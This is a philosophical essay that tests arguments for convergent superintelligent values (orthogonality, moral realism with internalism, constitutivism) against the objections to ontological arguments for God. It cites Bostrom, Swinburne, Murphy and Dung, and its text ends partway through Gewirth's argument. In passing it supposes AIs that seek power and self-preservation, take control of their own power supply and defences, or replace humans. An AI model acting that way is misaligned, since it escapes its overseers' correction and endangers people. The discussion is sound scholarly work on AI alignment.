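# A Priori Arguments for Convergent Superintelligent Values, Tested by the Objections to Necessary Beings

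## What is claimed about advanced minds, and why compare it with arguments for God?

Some philosophers and AI researchers have argued that any sufficiently advanced mind, whoever builds it and for whatever purpose, must come to hold certain values or behave in certain ways. One conclusion is that it would have to be morally good. Others are that it would have to seek power or strike bargains with its equals. These are *convergence claims*, meaning claims that minds that start out very different end up alike. The arguments for them reason from what it is to be intelligent, to be an agent or to know a moral truth, and rely little on how existing machines behave.

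Ontological arguments for God are a much older example of this kind of argument. They start from the idea of a perfect being and conclude that such a being exists. Philosophers have raised detailed objections to them since the eleventh century. A mind that outdoes every human at everything looks rather like a perfect being, so it is reasonable to ask whether the same objections count against convergence claims.

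### Intelligence and goals

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His early paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* describes a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. His 2014 book, quoted in the online notes of the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, describes it as an intellect that far outdoes humans at almost every kind of thinking anyone cares about. Here, a *superintelligence* is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all cognitive domains.

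The word "wisdom" in the early definition matters because most people would hesitate to call someone wise who had no idea what was worth wanting. That hesitation alone is enough to start an argument that superintelligence brings good values with it. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) uses "intelligence" more narrowly, to mean roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at predicting, planning and fitting means to ends. Bostrom illustrates the difference with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a person who cares about future pain in the ordinary way except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and who would therefore choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because such a person could still be a superb planner, which is all the paper's argument requires.

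A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants as a means. One of Bostrom's imaginary machines has the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. It would presumably also want electricity and memory, but only as means to counting, so it would stop wanting electricity if it found a way to count without it.

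### The orthogonality thesis, weak and strong

The standard opposing view to convergence claims is Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The name comes from a graph with intelligence and goals on perpendicular axes, where every point is a possible agent. "More or less" allows for a few exceptions. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, a defence of the thesis, Armstrong excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, since a mind that wants above all to be less capable will not stay capable for long. He also excludes goals so complicated that the agent would need planets' worth of material to write them down.

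The weak form of the thesis concerns only what is possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that almost any pairing of goal and intelligence is logically possible, though it may be hard in practice to give a machine the goal its makers intended. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky states the weak form as the claim that at least one agent in the whole space of designs pursues the goal in question. This could be true even if every machine anyone ever builds turns out to be kind. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accordingly describes the claim that such theoretical arguments support as "very weak".

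The strong form is Yudkowsky's and goes well beyond Bostrom's paper. Suppose aliens offered a fortune for every paperclip. People could work out how to make a great many without special difficulty, and a superintelligence offered the same deal would find it easier still. According to the strong form, a mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at getting them as the mind doing it for pay. It could recognize that paperclips are pointless and still want them, and it would not need an odd or wasteful design. Loosely, minds with strange goals are about as easy to build as any others, provided the goals themselves are equally tractable. "Easy" here refers only to the mind's internal workings, so a person could accept the strong form while thinking that nobody yet knows how to reliably put a chosen goal into a machine.

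Armstrong also distinguishes possible agents from agents humans could build. He argues for the thesis in both cases, but concedes that his arguments do not prove it in the second. For agents humans could build, he defends the more modest claim that high intelligence constrains final goals extremely little.

### What a convergence claim amounts to

The strongest form of convergence claim is that, necessarily, every sufficiently advanced agent has some feature V, such as concern for others' welfare. The weak orthogonality thesis implies the denial of this claim, which is that there could be a sufficiently advanced agent without V. A single possible counterexample therefore refutes the convergence claim, even if nobody ever builds such an agent.

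An earlier draft of Armstrong's paper, *General purpose intelligence*, separates two ways of rejecting orthogonality that are easy to confuse. "Incompleteness" is the claim that there are some goals no superintelligence of human design could have. "Convergence" is the claim that all such superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness is enough to contradict orthogonality for the minds humans could design, but it does not imply that those minds would all be good, or even similar.

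Convergence of values also differs from convergence of behaviour. Two agents with opposed final goals may both gather resources. Bostrom's paper presents a claim about this kind of convergence alongside the orthogonality thesis. His *instrumental convergence thesis* is that certain instrumental goals, such as self-preservation, would serve so wide a range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The two theses are consistent, and together they worry Bostrom because an agent with any final goal at all might still use means that are predictable and harmful.

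The difference between "likely" and "must" matters throughout this debate. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the best-known case for catastrophe from power-seeking AI needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that none of the leading defences establishes that version. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds "at least an element of truth" in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that anyone can predict much from it.

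Claims about moral values also vary in strength. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* contrasts the view in its title with the philosopher Peter Railton's hypothesis that minds learn to respond to moral considerations and to other features of their surroundings together, each kind of learning depending on the other. If Railton is right, highly intelligent systems would by default have appropriate moral abilities, though exceptions remain possible. *Against Coercion* (2026) makes an even more cautious claim, that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI will agree about values. Both of these claims are compatible with the weak orthogonality thesis. Railton's, if true, would count against the strong form, because a mind that didn't respond to moral considerations would be harder to make or worse at other things.

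"Probably" claims also tend to need evidence. A claim is *a priori* when someone can know it by reasoning, without observing the world, as with a theorem of arithmetic. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects orthogonality on empirical grounds. It argues that knowledge and values evolved together in living organisms, in the service of survival and growth. That may be right, but objections to ontological arguments don't apply to it, because they target arguments that claim to need no such facts.

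Four families of argument use this kind of reasoning to try to establish convergence. Some writers combine moral realism (there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks or wants) with internalism (sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it), and infer that a superintelligence would know what is good and be moved to do it. Constitutivists hold that certain norms bind every agent, including any superintelligent one, because following them is part of what being an agent is. The argument from instrumental reasons is that almost any final goal gives a capable agent reason to preserve itself and gain power. Other writers appeal to *acausal trade*, cooperation between agents who cannot communicate but can predict each other's decisions, to argue that superintelligences in separate universes would settle on a single compromise between their values.

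### Possible worlds, and one rule about necessity

These arguments depend heavily on the word "must", which philosophers usually explain through *possible worlds*, complete ways that things could have been. A proposition is necessary if it is true in every possible world and possible if it is true in at least one. For example, "7 is a prime number" is necessary, while "Paris is the capital of France" is true but not necessary, because in some possible worlds the capital is Lyon. A *necessary being*, if there is one, exists in every possible world.

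This kind of possibility differs from what people mean by "it's possible, for all I know". A forty-digit number that nobody has checked may, for all anyone knows, be prime. But if it is in fact composite, it is composite in every possible world, so it could never have been prime in the sense meant here.

Logicians have several systems for reasoning about necessity. The one that matters here is called S5, and its distinctive principle is that whatever is possible is necessarily possible. With ◇ for "possibly" and □ for "necessarily", this is ◇p → □◇p. Put "not q" in place of p and turn the conditional around, so that it runs from the denial of its second half to the denial of its first, and the result is the rule that modal arguments for God rely on:

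◇□q → □q

In the modal logic S5, whatever is possibly necessary is necessary. Suppose q is necessary in some possible world. Then q is true in every world that is possible relative to that one. In S5 every world is possible relative to every other, so q is true in all of them, including the actual world.

The weak orthogonality thesis claims that something is possible, so in S5 it is either necessarily true or necessarily false. The same is true of the "must" versions of convergence. A proof on either side would settle the question, but an impression that a clever paperclip-maker is possible, or that it isn't, may be no more reliable than a guess about the forty-digit number.

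### Two arguments for God

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments* characterises such arguments as ones whose premises supposedly come from some source other than observation of the world, such as reason alone. The first and most famous is by Anselm of Canterbury, in a work of 1078. Anselm's term for God is "that than which no greater can be conceived", and his opponent is the fool who denies that there is a God. Following the Encyclopedia's reconstruction, with "G" for Anselm's phrase, the argument goes:

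1. When the fool hears the words for G, he understands them.
2. Whatever someone understands exists in the understanding.
3. So G exists in the understanding.
4. If G exists in the understanding, one can conceive of G as existing in reality too.
5. Existing in reality makes G greater than existing in the understanding alone would.
6. Nobody can conceive of anything greater than G.
7. So G exists in reality.

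The last step is meant to work by contradiction. If G existed only in the understanding, then by steps 4 and 5 one could conceive of something greater than G, which step 6 rules out. According to the Encyclopedia, it is doubtful that the conclusion follows from the steps as written. Anselm also leaves several questions open, including what makes one thing greater than another, whether the same thing can exist both in the understanding and in reality, and whether it has the same properties in both. Without answers, it is hard to know what else Anselm's assumptions would prove. His contemporary Gaunilo thought they would also prove that a perfect island exists.

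The modern version drops talk of the understanding and uses possible worlds. Alvin Plantinga, who gave it its best-known form in 1974, defines a maximally great being as one that exists necessarily and is essentially omnipotent, omniscient and morally perfect, "essentially" meaning that it could not exist without being so. The argument is short:

1. It is possible that God exists. (This is the *possibility premise*.)
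2. Necessarily, if God exists, then God exists necessarily.
3. So it is possible that God exists necessarily. (From 1 and 2.)
4. What is possibly necessary is necessary. (The S5 rule.)
5. So God exists necessarily, and therefore exists.

The argument is valid if S5 is the right logic for this kind of possibility, which most parties grant for the sake of argument. The second premise is true by Plantinga's definition, so whether the proof succeeds depends on the first, which looks like its most modest line. An atheist can start from the equally modest-looking premise that God possibly does not exist and reach the opposite conclusion by the same reasoning.

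### The likeness, and where it stops

Dung reports an argument from opponents of orthogonality that a superintelligence is by definition better than humans in every other cognitive domain, so one should expect it to be better at moral reasoning too. It would then recognise that single-mindedly producing paperclips is not a worthwhile goal. Dung does not compare this to theology, but it clearly resembles Anselm's argument for God. Both arguments build "greatest" or "better at everything" into a definition, then draw from it a substantial conclusion that one would have expected to need separate evidence.

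Other papers compare religion and AI for different purposes. Sceptical theists answer the problem of evil by arguing that humans cannot tell whether an apparently pointless evil really is pointless. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher compares this argument to Bostrom's warning that humans cannot tell whether an apparently friendly machine really is friendly. Danaher adds in a footnote that denying orthogonality is popular among some theists, and cites Richard Swinburne's view that omniscience may imply perfect goodness, which is a convergence claim about a single being. In *Playing God*, Redding attributes the rejection of orthogonality to classical Christianity as a whole, on the ground that true intelligence naturally aligns with goodness.

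Barta (2023), in *The Tri-Opti Compatibility Problem for Godlike Superintelligence*, speaks of "applied theology", but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Swinburne. Barta maps the traditional divine attributes onto a machine that is as capable, knowledgeable and good as physically possible, and argues that nothing could have all three at their best, because optimising one usually worsens another. Danaher's comparison is with the problem of evil, and Barta's is with the coherence of the divine attributes. The parallel with ontological arguments is separate and should be judged on its own merits.

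The comparison is limited because an ontological argument concludes that something exists, while a convergence claim is conditional: *if* there is a mind of a certain kind, then it is good, or seeks power. That could be true even if no such mind ever appears. Immanuel Kant's objection to ontological arguments, the most famous one, therefore does not carry over. Kant held that these arguments treat existence as a "real predicate", a feature to list in the description of a thing alongside its power or knowledge. Whether or not that objection succeeds against Anselm, someone can argue that any superintelligence would be good without listing existence among its features.

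A related difficulty remains, though, when a conclusion is built into a definition. The Encyclopedia considers a version of Descartes's argument on which God has every perfection by definition, and existence is a perfection. It follows only that *by definition* God has existence, and a well-informed atheist will agree but add that nothing fits the definition. Similarly, if someone defines intelligence so that no mind with worthless goals counts as intelligent, then "if it is superintelligent, its goals are good" is true, but it doesn't show whether a given machine is safe. We would still need to know whether powerful machines will fit the definition. Yudkowsky replies to such definitions that a machine able to enclose a star and harvest its energy has that ability whether or not the word "intelligent" applies to it.

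### What would count as success

Many bad arguments have true conclusions, so an argument has to be judged by more than whether its conclusion is true. By the Encyclopedia's standard, an ontological argument succeeds if it should make atheists and agnostics recognise a good reason to believe in God that they had not recognised before. The word "should" matters because listeners can reject or accept an argument for bad reasons, such as stubbornness or tiredness. True premises and valid logic are not enough for success. If theists are right, "God exists and 2 + 2 = 4, therefore God exists" has both, but it gives nobody a reason to believe in God.

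Plantinga admitted that his versions of the modal argument "cannot, perhaps, be said to prove or establish their conclusion", but maintained that they show that belief in God is rational, because it is rational to accept the central premise. The Encyclopedia objects that anyone who thinks belief in God is irrational will think the same of accepting the premise. It also reports a fairly wide consensus, including among theists, that no known ontological argument passes the stricter test, though it allows that an undiscovered one might.

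The same test applies to convergence claims, but the audience is now people who doubt that an advanced mind must be good. The question is whether the argument shows them something they had overlooked or only repeats, in a premise, what they already doubt. Armstrong set a similar standard from the other side. He wrote that his draft would succeed if it forced people who expect a clever enough AI to work out the right morality to give positive arguments for that view instead of assuming it.

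Critics of ontological arguments have three objections that apply even when the logic is sound. The first is to offer a *parody*, an argument of the same form with equally acceptable premises, whose conclusion is absurd or contradicts the original one. The second is *modal collapse*, which critics have pressed against the logician Kurt Gödel's version. They charge that its premises imply that every truth is necessary, so nothing could have been otherwise. The third is that the argument depends on hidden premises about perfection, so that its conclusion comes from an unstated view of what makes a being great, or a mind wise, rather than from the definition.

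## Would a mind that knew what is good have to do it?

The most direct argument that intelligence leads to good values is based on knowledge. A mind that knows more than anyone else should know right from wrong, and it seems odd that it could know an act is wrong and feel no reluctance to do it. Theologians worked on this idea long before anyone worried about machines, because most believe that God is all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good. If God's goodness followed from his knowledge and power, they would not have to assume it separately.

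### Two versions of one argument

Richard Swinburne, a philosopher of religion at Oxford, has long defended a derivation of this kind. In *God's Moral Goodness* (2022), he rejects ontological arguments and argues for God's existence from observed facts, treating an everlasting person of unlimited power as the simplest explanation of the universe and its laws. He then derives this person's goodness from its power and knowledge, a step that needs no observation. This step is conditional, as convergence claims are, so it resembles them more closely than Anselm's or Plantinga's arguments do.

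Swinburne reasons that an omnipotent being is not subject to inclinations it has not chosen. It therefore chooses among actions purely by what it knows about them, including which are good and which are better than others. Believing that one action is better than another entails being more motivated to do it, because someone whom such beliefs did not motivate would not have the concept of moral goodness. People often believe one action is best and do another, but only because non-rational inclinations interfere. An omnipotent being has no such inclinations, so it always does the best action open to it.

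Sometimes there is no best action. If stars are good things, a creator could always do better by making more of them. Swinburne allows for this by concluding that the being does the best action where there is one, one of the equal best where several tie, and otherwise a good one. It never does a bad one. He calls such a being "best-acting".

In *Swinburne on the Perfect Goodness of God*, Bowen (2012) put an earlier version of the argument into numbered steps and sent them to Swinburne, who replied that the formulation was very good. This version adds the premise that a person could be both omniscient and perfectly free. Without that premise, "every omniscient and perfectly free being is good" might be true only in the empty way that "every round square is good" is true. So even this conditional argument needs a possibility premise to be informative.

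The AI version developed in the work of Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who mostly defends orthogonality. In a footnote to his blog post *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, Häggström (2014) wondered whether some unknown principle of nature makes every sufficiently intelligent creature discover objective morality and act on it. He guessed not, but added that nobody had deductively demonstrated the orthogonality thesis either. In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, a journal article published online in 2018, Häggström (2019) counted moral realism among four challenges to the standard theory of what advanced AI would want, and judged the challenges "far from conclusive".

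Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, breaks the idea into three parts. There must be an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn what it is, and any such agent that has learned it must be compelled to act on it. Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it, but does not rule it out. Neither Häggström nor Swinburne refers to the other's argument, yet the steps match closely:

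| Step | Swinburne on God | The argument about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are truths about what a being of unlimited knowledge and power ought to do. | There are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants. |
| 2 | The being knows every truth, including these. | Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn these truths, so a superintelligence would know them. |
| 3 | Believing an action to be best entails being most strongly motivated to do it. | Sincerely judging that one ought to do something entails being motivated to do it. |
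| 4 | No non-rational inclination opposes this motive. | Nothing else the superintelligence wants outweighs this motive. |
| 5 | So the being does what is best, where anything is best. | So the superintelligence acts morally. |

Häggström doesn't need the fourth step, because the internalism in the Tall Order is strong enough to compel action. On ordinary internalism, knowing what is good gives an agent only some motivation, which other motives may outweigh, so an argument that uses it has to add the step. The AI version is at a disadvantage here, because Swinburne can at least argue that omnipotence excludes unchosen inclinations, whereas a machine gets its first desires from whoever builds or trains it. A strong enough desire for paperclips might outweigh the machine's motivation to do good. Bostrom likewise observed in *The Superintelligent Will* that a standing desire of overriding strength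 could move an agent, however intelligent, to any course of action.

The essay *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* makes a weaker claim, that superintelligent agents are "very likely" to be moral. It reasons that intelligence tends to bring true beliefs, including true moral beliefs, and that these constrain final goals. Some human evidence supports a tendency like this. Dung reports the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazism, Werner Heisenberg being the most striking exception. But those scientists had a human upbringing and human feelings. Their record may show that intelligence helps people who already care about others to see what caring requires, which would not tell us much about a mind that never cared.

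The first step matters because intelligence also protects against false beliefs. In Häggström's example, the cleverer an agent gets, the less likely it is to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If there are no objective moral truths, a superintelligence might fail to believe that killing people is bad in itself precisely because it is so good at avoiding error.

### Murphy's objection

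Mark Murphy, a philosopher at Georgetown University, believes in a perfect God but thinks Swinburne's argument fails at its first step. He makes the case at length in *God's Own Ethics* (2017). In a shorter reply to Swinburne, *God is Not Best-Acting* (2022), he concedes that if there were truths about what God morally ought to do, God would know them and the argument would succeed, but he claims that there are no such truths.

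"It would be best if God did this" may mean that the world would be better, from an impartial point of view, if God did it. In that sense it would also be best if rain fell on a field during a drought, even though clouds have no duties. The sentence may instead mean that doing it is the right decision for God to make. Swinburne needs this second meaning, because only a truth about what the being itself should choose could be expected to move it. A being with no obligations never breaks one, but this doesn't help Swinburne predict what God would do, because no prediction follows from the absence of obligations.

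Murphy's argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of reason. A *requiring* reason is one that an agent must act on unless there is a reason against doing so. If I can cross a room without stepping on your toes, your toes give me a requiring reason to take that route. A *justifying* reason makes an action sensible without demanding it. Fine weather is a justifying reason to go for a walk, and someone who stays indoors needs no excuse. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

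1. There are truths about what God morally ought to do only if God has decisive reasons of a moral kind.
2. Reasons of a moral kind, in the sense Swinburne needs, are requiring reasons to promote the well-being of creatures and prevent harm to them.
3. The leading explanations of why anyone has such reasons appeal to features that God lacks.
4. So it is doubtful that God has such reasons, and therefore doubtful that there are any such truths.

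Murphy supports the third step by going through the main traditions in moral philosophy. Followers of Thomas Hobbes hold that people have reason to treat each other decently because they are vulnerable to and dependent on one another, but God is neither. David Hume's followers appeal to psychological dispositions, such as human sentiments, that a being can lack and still be rational, and God has no such dispositions. On the Kantian view that Murphy finds most plausible, each of us is merely one person among others, so it would be arbitrary to value oneself as a rational being and ignore the rest. God is not one person among others, but the source of everything else. Aristotle's followers hold that acting well depends on the kind of thing one is, and God does not belong to our kind.

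Another possibility is that rational creatures have intrinsic value, which gives every possible rational agent a reason to look after them. Murphy thinks this is the best hope for Swinburne's side but finds it contentious. It also fits poorly with a perfect God, who is supposed to be the source of whatever goodness creatures have. Murphy finds it very implausible that goodness creatures get from God could bind God.

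Murphy concludes that the good of creatures gives God only justifying reasons. God can rationally prevent a person's suffering for that person's sake, but needs no reason to allow it. Suffering is then no longer evidence against a perfect God, a consequence Murphy welcomes. The drawback is that we can no longer infer from God's perfection how God will treat anyone.

Murphy does keep one restriction, that God never intends evil. He argues that intending evil would be an unfitting response to God's own goodness, so the restriction does not depend on the value of creatures. It still permits making use of foreseen evils, as someone who buys life insurance makes use of their coming death without intending to die. A machine under a similar restriction would not be especially safe, because it might cover the farmland with factories, foreseeing that everyone would starve but not intending it.

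### Swinburne's reply

Swinburne had already argued that God's responsibilities should resemble those of parents, only on a larger scale. Parents owe their children something because they helped bring them into existence. An agent's obligation to make an outcome good grows with its share in causing it, and God is the full cause of every creature. Murphy answered that a more exalted being might be subject to a different and higher morality.

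In *Response to Papers Critiquing “God’s Moral Goodness”*, Swinburne (2023) holds that the same very general principles apply to God and to humans, but how they apply depends on an agent's power, knowledge, freedom and share in causing things. On his view, parents have limited obligations to their own children for a limited time, while God has much wider obligations to all children. God may also do things that parents may not, such as imposing very serious suffering on children for some good to them or to others.

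Swinburne also takes up the question, from Plato's *Euthyphro*, of whether what God does is good because God does it, or God does it because it is good. Swinburne takes Murphy to favour the first answer and objects that the meaning of "morally good" rules it out. The phrase gets its meaning partly from clear examples, such as promoting the well-being of others, so a morally good being with no concern for creatures would be a contradiction. Omnipotence does not include the power to do what is contradictory, so being required to care for creatures does not limit God's power.

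This may well be right about what the words mean, but Murphy can accept it and say that God is then not "morally good" in that sense. *Perfect Goodness*, Murphy's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the example of a frog to explain how a perfect being could lack a feature that we admire in people. A perfect frog has webbed toes, but nobody expects a perfect being to have them. Webbed toes are an "impure" perfection, an excellence only for things with certain limitations. Murphy suspects that moral goodness is impure too. Perfect agency would be a pure perfection, but it implies only that God acts perfectly on whatever reasons God has.

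Swinburne's account of meaning also makes the third step of his own argument harder to defend, because the more definite the content of morality is, the less obvious it is that knowing it must motivate every possible mind. If "this is morally bad" partly means "this damages the well-being of others", a being could know that an act was bad in this sense and still ask why that should matter to it. Häggström describes the same reaction in a machine whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. If told that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, the machine could agree and carry on.

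### Which of these features would a machine lack?

Murphy writes about God, not machines, so anyone using the objection against the AI argument has to check again whether each feature applies to a superintelligence. It would share only some of God's exemptions.

A superintelligent machine would be vulnerable, at least at first, because people could damage its hardware or cut off its electricity. On a Hobbesian view, it would therefore have reason to keep on good terms with them. But Hobbesians usually assume that the parties are roughly equal as well as vulnerable to each other. If the machine came to control its own power supply and defences, its Hobbesian reasons to respect human interests would fade, though it might still have such reasons to respect the interests of other machines as strong as itself.

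Whether a superintelligence had anything like human sympathy would depend on how people made it. Its designers might manage to give it sympathy, or it might learn some from human examples, but the definition of superintelligence doesn't include sympathy. On a Humean view, then, morality would motivate some superintelligences and not others, as the orthogonality thesis would predict. The Aristotelian account supports convergence even less, because a machine is not a human being. If artefacts have their own standards of excellence at all, an excellent paperclip-maker is presumably one that makes a lot of paperclips.

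On the Kantian account, however, Murphy's reason for exempting God doesn't exempt a superintelligence, which, unlike God, would be one agent among others. It did not create the people around it, and being cleverer than they are is a weak excuse for ignoring them, just as it is between people. It may be exempt for another reason, because the Kantian argument starts from how a rational being has to value itself, and a paperclip-maker might regard itself as equipment. Whether an agent could think of itself that way is a question for constitutivists, who hold that being an agent already commits one to certain norms.

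Murphy's case against the appeal to intrinsic value is also weaker when applied to machines. His strongest reason for denying that the value of creatures could bind God was that God is its source, but no machine is the source of the value of human beings. The more general complaint that the theory is contentious still applies, and it is fair but much less damaging.

Murphy's objection is therefore weaker against the AI argument than against Swinburne's. A philosopher could consistently believe that morality binds every machine but not God. At the fourth step, however, the AI argument is weaker than Swinburne's, because a machine could easily have desires that oppose a moral motive.

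### The expert who doesn't care

In his reply to the AI argument, Leonard Dung grants that there are moral truths and that a superintelligence would be excellent at working them out. He even grants a form of internalism that allows no exceptions. But he thinks the argument still fails because it rests on a misunderstanding of internalism.

The usual objection to internalism is the *amoralist*, a person who understands morality very well and is entirely unmoved by it. Such a person might write good papers on ethics and give sound moral advice, yet feel no inclination to follow it. Psychopaths may be real examples. Internalists usually accept that people could behave like this, but deny that such people sincerely judge that they ought to act. On one account, an amoralist who says "stealing is wrong" is only reporting what other people call wrong. On another, the amoralist is not fully competent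 with moral words.

Internalism is thus a claim about which states of mind count as moral judgements, not a prediction that a certain kind of knowledge will cause a certain kind of behaviour. If a superintelligence announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, the internalist would have to say that it was not making a sincere moral judgement, but could still accept that the event is possible, which, as Dung remarks, "is not comforting."

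The reply shows that the second step, that a superintelligence would know the moral truths, is ambiguous. The evidence for this step is that such a mind would be better than us at answering difficult questions, including moral ones. That supports the claim that it would give the right answers, but not that it would *sincerely judge* them to be right, if sincere judgment requires motivation. To establish that the machine would judge sincerely, we would first have to show that it was motivated, which is what the argument is supposed to prove.

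Swinburne seems better protected here, because an omniscient being by definition believes every truth, including any moral truths about what it should do. But if nobody can have the concept of goodness without being drawn to the good, then calling a being omniscient already implies that it has good motives. A critic could describe a being that knows every fact about what helps and harms people but is indifferent to all of it, and Swinburne would have to answer that this being isn't quite omniscient. The evil-god challenge, which asks why an all-powerful being should not be perfectly wicked instead, also questions this link between knowledge and good motives.

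Dung also cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, in which about 65% of metaethicists (specialists in the nature of morality) accepted or leaned towards moral realism, against 26% for anti-realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, while 45% favoured externalism, which allows sincere moral judgement without motivation. Each premise has substantial support, but the argument needs both. Based on these totals, between about 6% and 41% of metaethicists could hold both. If the views were unrelated, the figure would be around 27%. Dung thinks it clear that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would probably make the true figure lower.

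It would be even lower for the strong internalism that the argument uses. Many internalists accept only a conditional version, on which moral judgement motivates people who meet some condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might not meet that condition.

### What a defender can still say

The most promising answer appeals to reasons rather than motives. Some internalists hold that whoever judges that they ought to act has a *reason* to do so, whether or not they feel motivated. The Encyclopedia's entry discusses a stronger version, on which the morally best action is always the one the agent has most reason to do. If a fully rational agent also does what it has most reason to do, it will always do what is morally best. On this view, the unmoved expert is failing to respond to reasons that apply to it, even if it was never making sincere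 moral judgements.

Murphy believes that Swinburne relies on a view like this anyway, since it explains why moral knowledge would move a being whose only desires came from reason. The view escapes Dung's objection, which targets claims about motivation, but it makes the AI argument depend on a demanding idea of rationality. An agent could be superb at getting what it wants and still ignore reasons to want something else, and Bostrom's definition of intelligence covers only skill at achieving goals. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have argued that the case for AI risk switches between a narrow and a broad sense of "intelligence" at about this point. The view also brings back Murphy's question of whether the agent has those reasons at all. The Kantian account and intrinsic value are the best hopes of showing that a machine does.

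Another answer starts by accepting Dung's reclassification. If the unmoved machine makes no genuine moral judgements, it has no moral knowledge, so it does not outdo humans in every cognitive domain and isn't a superintelligence. Every real superintelligence is therefore good. This argument is valid if moral knowledge counts as a cognitive domain, but it makes superintelligences good by definition, and a machine that failed only this part of the definition could be just as dangerous.

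The defender can fairly complain that opponents, too, sometimes assume what they need to prove. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why a paperclip-maker could not see that preserving ecosystems was worthier and switch to that. Häggström answered that a machine that switched would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been more complicated, such as making paperclips until it found something better. Häggström later admitted that this answer was somewhat circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which the Tall Order, if true, would rule out.

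A sound argument that a mind would do what is best would not necessarily be good news for humans either. Häggström recalls Bostrom's scenario in which the true morality is to maximise the balance of pleasure over suffering. Human brains are an inefficient way to produce pleasure, so a perfectly moral superintelligence might replace us with matter arranged to feel as much of it as possible. Swinburne's God raises a milder form of the same worry, because he may rightly impose suffering that no parent may. We would still have to find out what is best before we could feel safe.

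### The fallen angel

Christian theology has an example of a superior intellect that willed badly. Angels were traditionally thought to be far more intelligent than humans and to have no bodies to distract them, yet some of them, led by the devil, turned against God. This could not have happened if knowing the good guaranteed doing it in any mind without bodily appetites. The medieval theologians Anselm and Thomas Aquinas both tried to explain how it was possible.

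Anselm's dialogue *De casu diaboli* ("On the Fall of the Devil") imagines God making an angel in stages. At one stage the angel has only a will for happiness, so it necessarily wants to be happy. The greater the happiness it can conceive of, the more it wants, until it wants to be like God. Anselm says this angel would be neither just nor unjust, because it could not want anything else. A machine with a single final goal is rather like this angel, and making it more intelligent would only expand its idea of what there was to want.

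In Anselm's account, the actual angels also received a will for justice, which let them keep their desire for happiness within proper limits. The good angels kept this will, but the devil gave it up for some further advantage that God had not granted. He knew that he ought not to want that advantage, so moral ignorance doesn't explain his fall. When asked why the devil willed this, the teacher in the dialogue can say only that he willed it and that no earlier cause made him.

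In the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas tries to explain the devil's sin by how he chose. One can sin by choosing something bad, which always involves some ignorance or error, or by choosing something good in the wrong way, without regard to the rule that ought to govern the choice. Aquinas says the devil sinned in the second way, by seeking his own good without submitting to God's will. This required no false belief, only a failure to consider something he should have considered. Aquinas also holds that the fallen angels kept all their natural knowledge and that their wills are now fixed in evil.

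None of this refutes Swinburne, because an angel is neither omniscient nor omnipotent. It does count against his view that agents go wrong because of non-rational inclinations, since Aquinas's angels have none of the bodily passions that lead people astray. A superintelligence is also more like an angel than like God, because it is a created mind with great but limited knowledge and whatever will its makers gave it. Aquinas did think that some creatures, the blessed in heaven, cannot sin, since they see no point in it. But he attributed this to their direct vision of God, which he thought no created intellect, however great, could reach by its natural powers.

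## Does being an agent at all commit one to moral values?

Anyone who argues from moral knowledge has to find moral truths for the superintelligence to know, and then explain why knowing them would motivate it. Constitutivists try to avoid both tasks. They start from the fact that a superintelligence would act, and argue that certain norms apply to anything that acts. They often compare these norms to the rules of a game. A chess player who moves a bishop straight up the board has made a mistake because the rule is part of playing chess, and it needs no basis outside the game.

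In *The Magic of Constitutivism* (2015), Michael Smith notes that constitutivists agree that reasons for action can be derived from the nature of agency, but not on which reasons follow. One might arrive at Kantian duties and another at the pursuit of pleasure. In *Constitutivism on rabbits hats and holy grails*, David Enoch, a leading critic, still calls the idea natural and attractive, because it could account for reasons, and perhaps morality, without any mystery about what they are or how people know them. Constitutivism would also suit the claim that superintelligences would converge on the same values, since they might have nothing in common except that they act, and on this view that could be enough.

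### Gewirth's argument

The most ambitious derivation comes from Alan Gewirth, who taught at the University of Chicago and published it in *Reason and Morality* (1978). Gewirth addresses an agent who accepts no moral principles whatever, and asks only what that agent must accept to avoid self-contradiction. Following the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, the agent has to reason roughly like this:

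1. I act, by my own choice, for some purpose E.
2. So I regard E as good, meaning worth achieving by whatever standards I have.
3. Whatever my purposes are, I need freedom and well-being to achieve them.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me, and I must have them.
5. So other agents ought not to interfere with them. In other words, I have a right to them.
6. My ground for claiming this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
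7. So every agent has a right to freedom and well-being.

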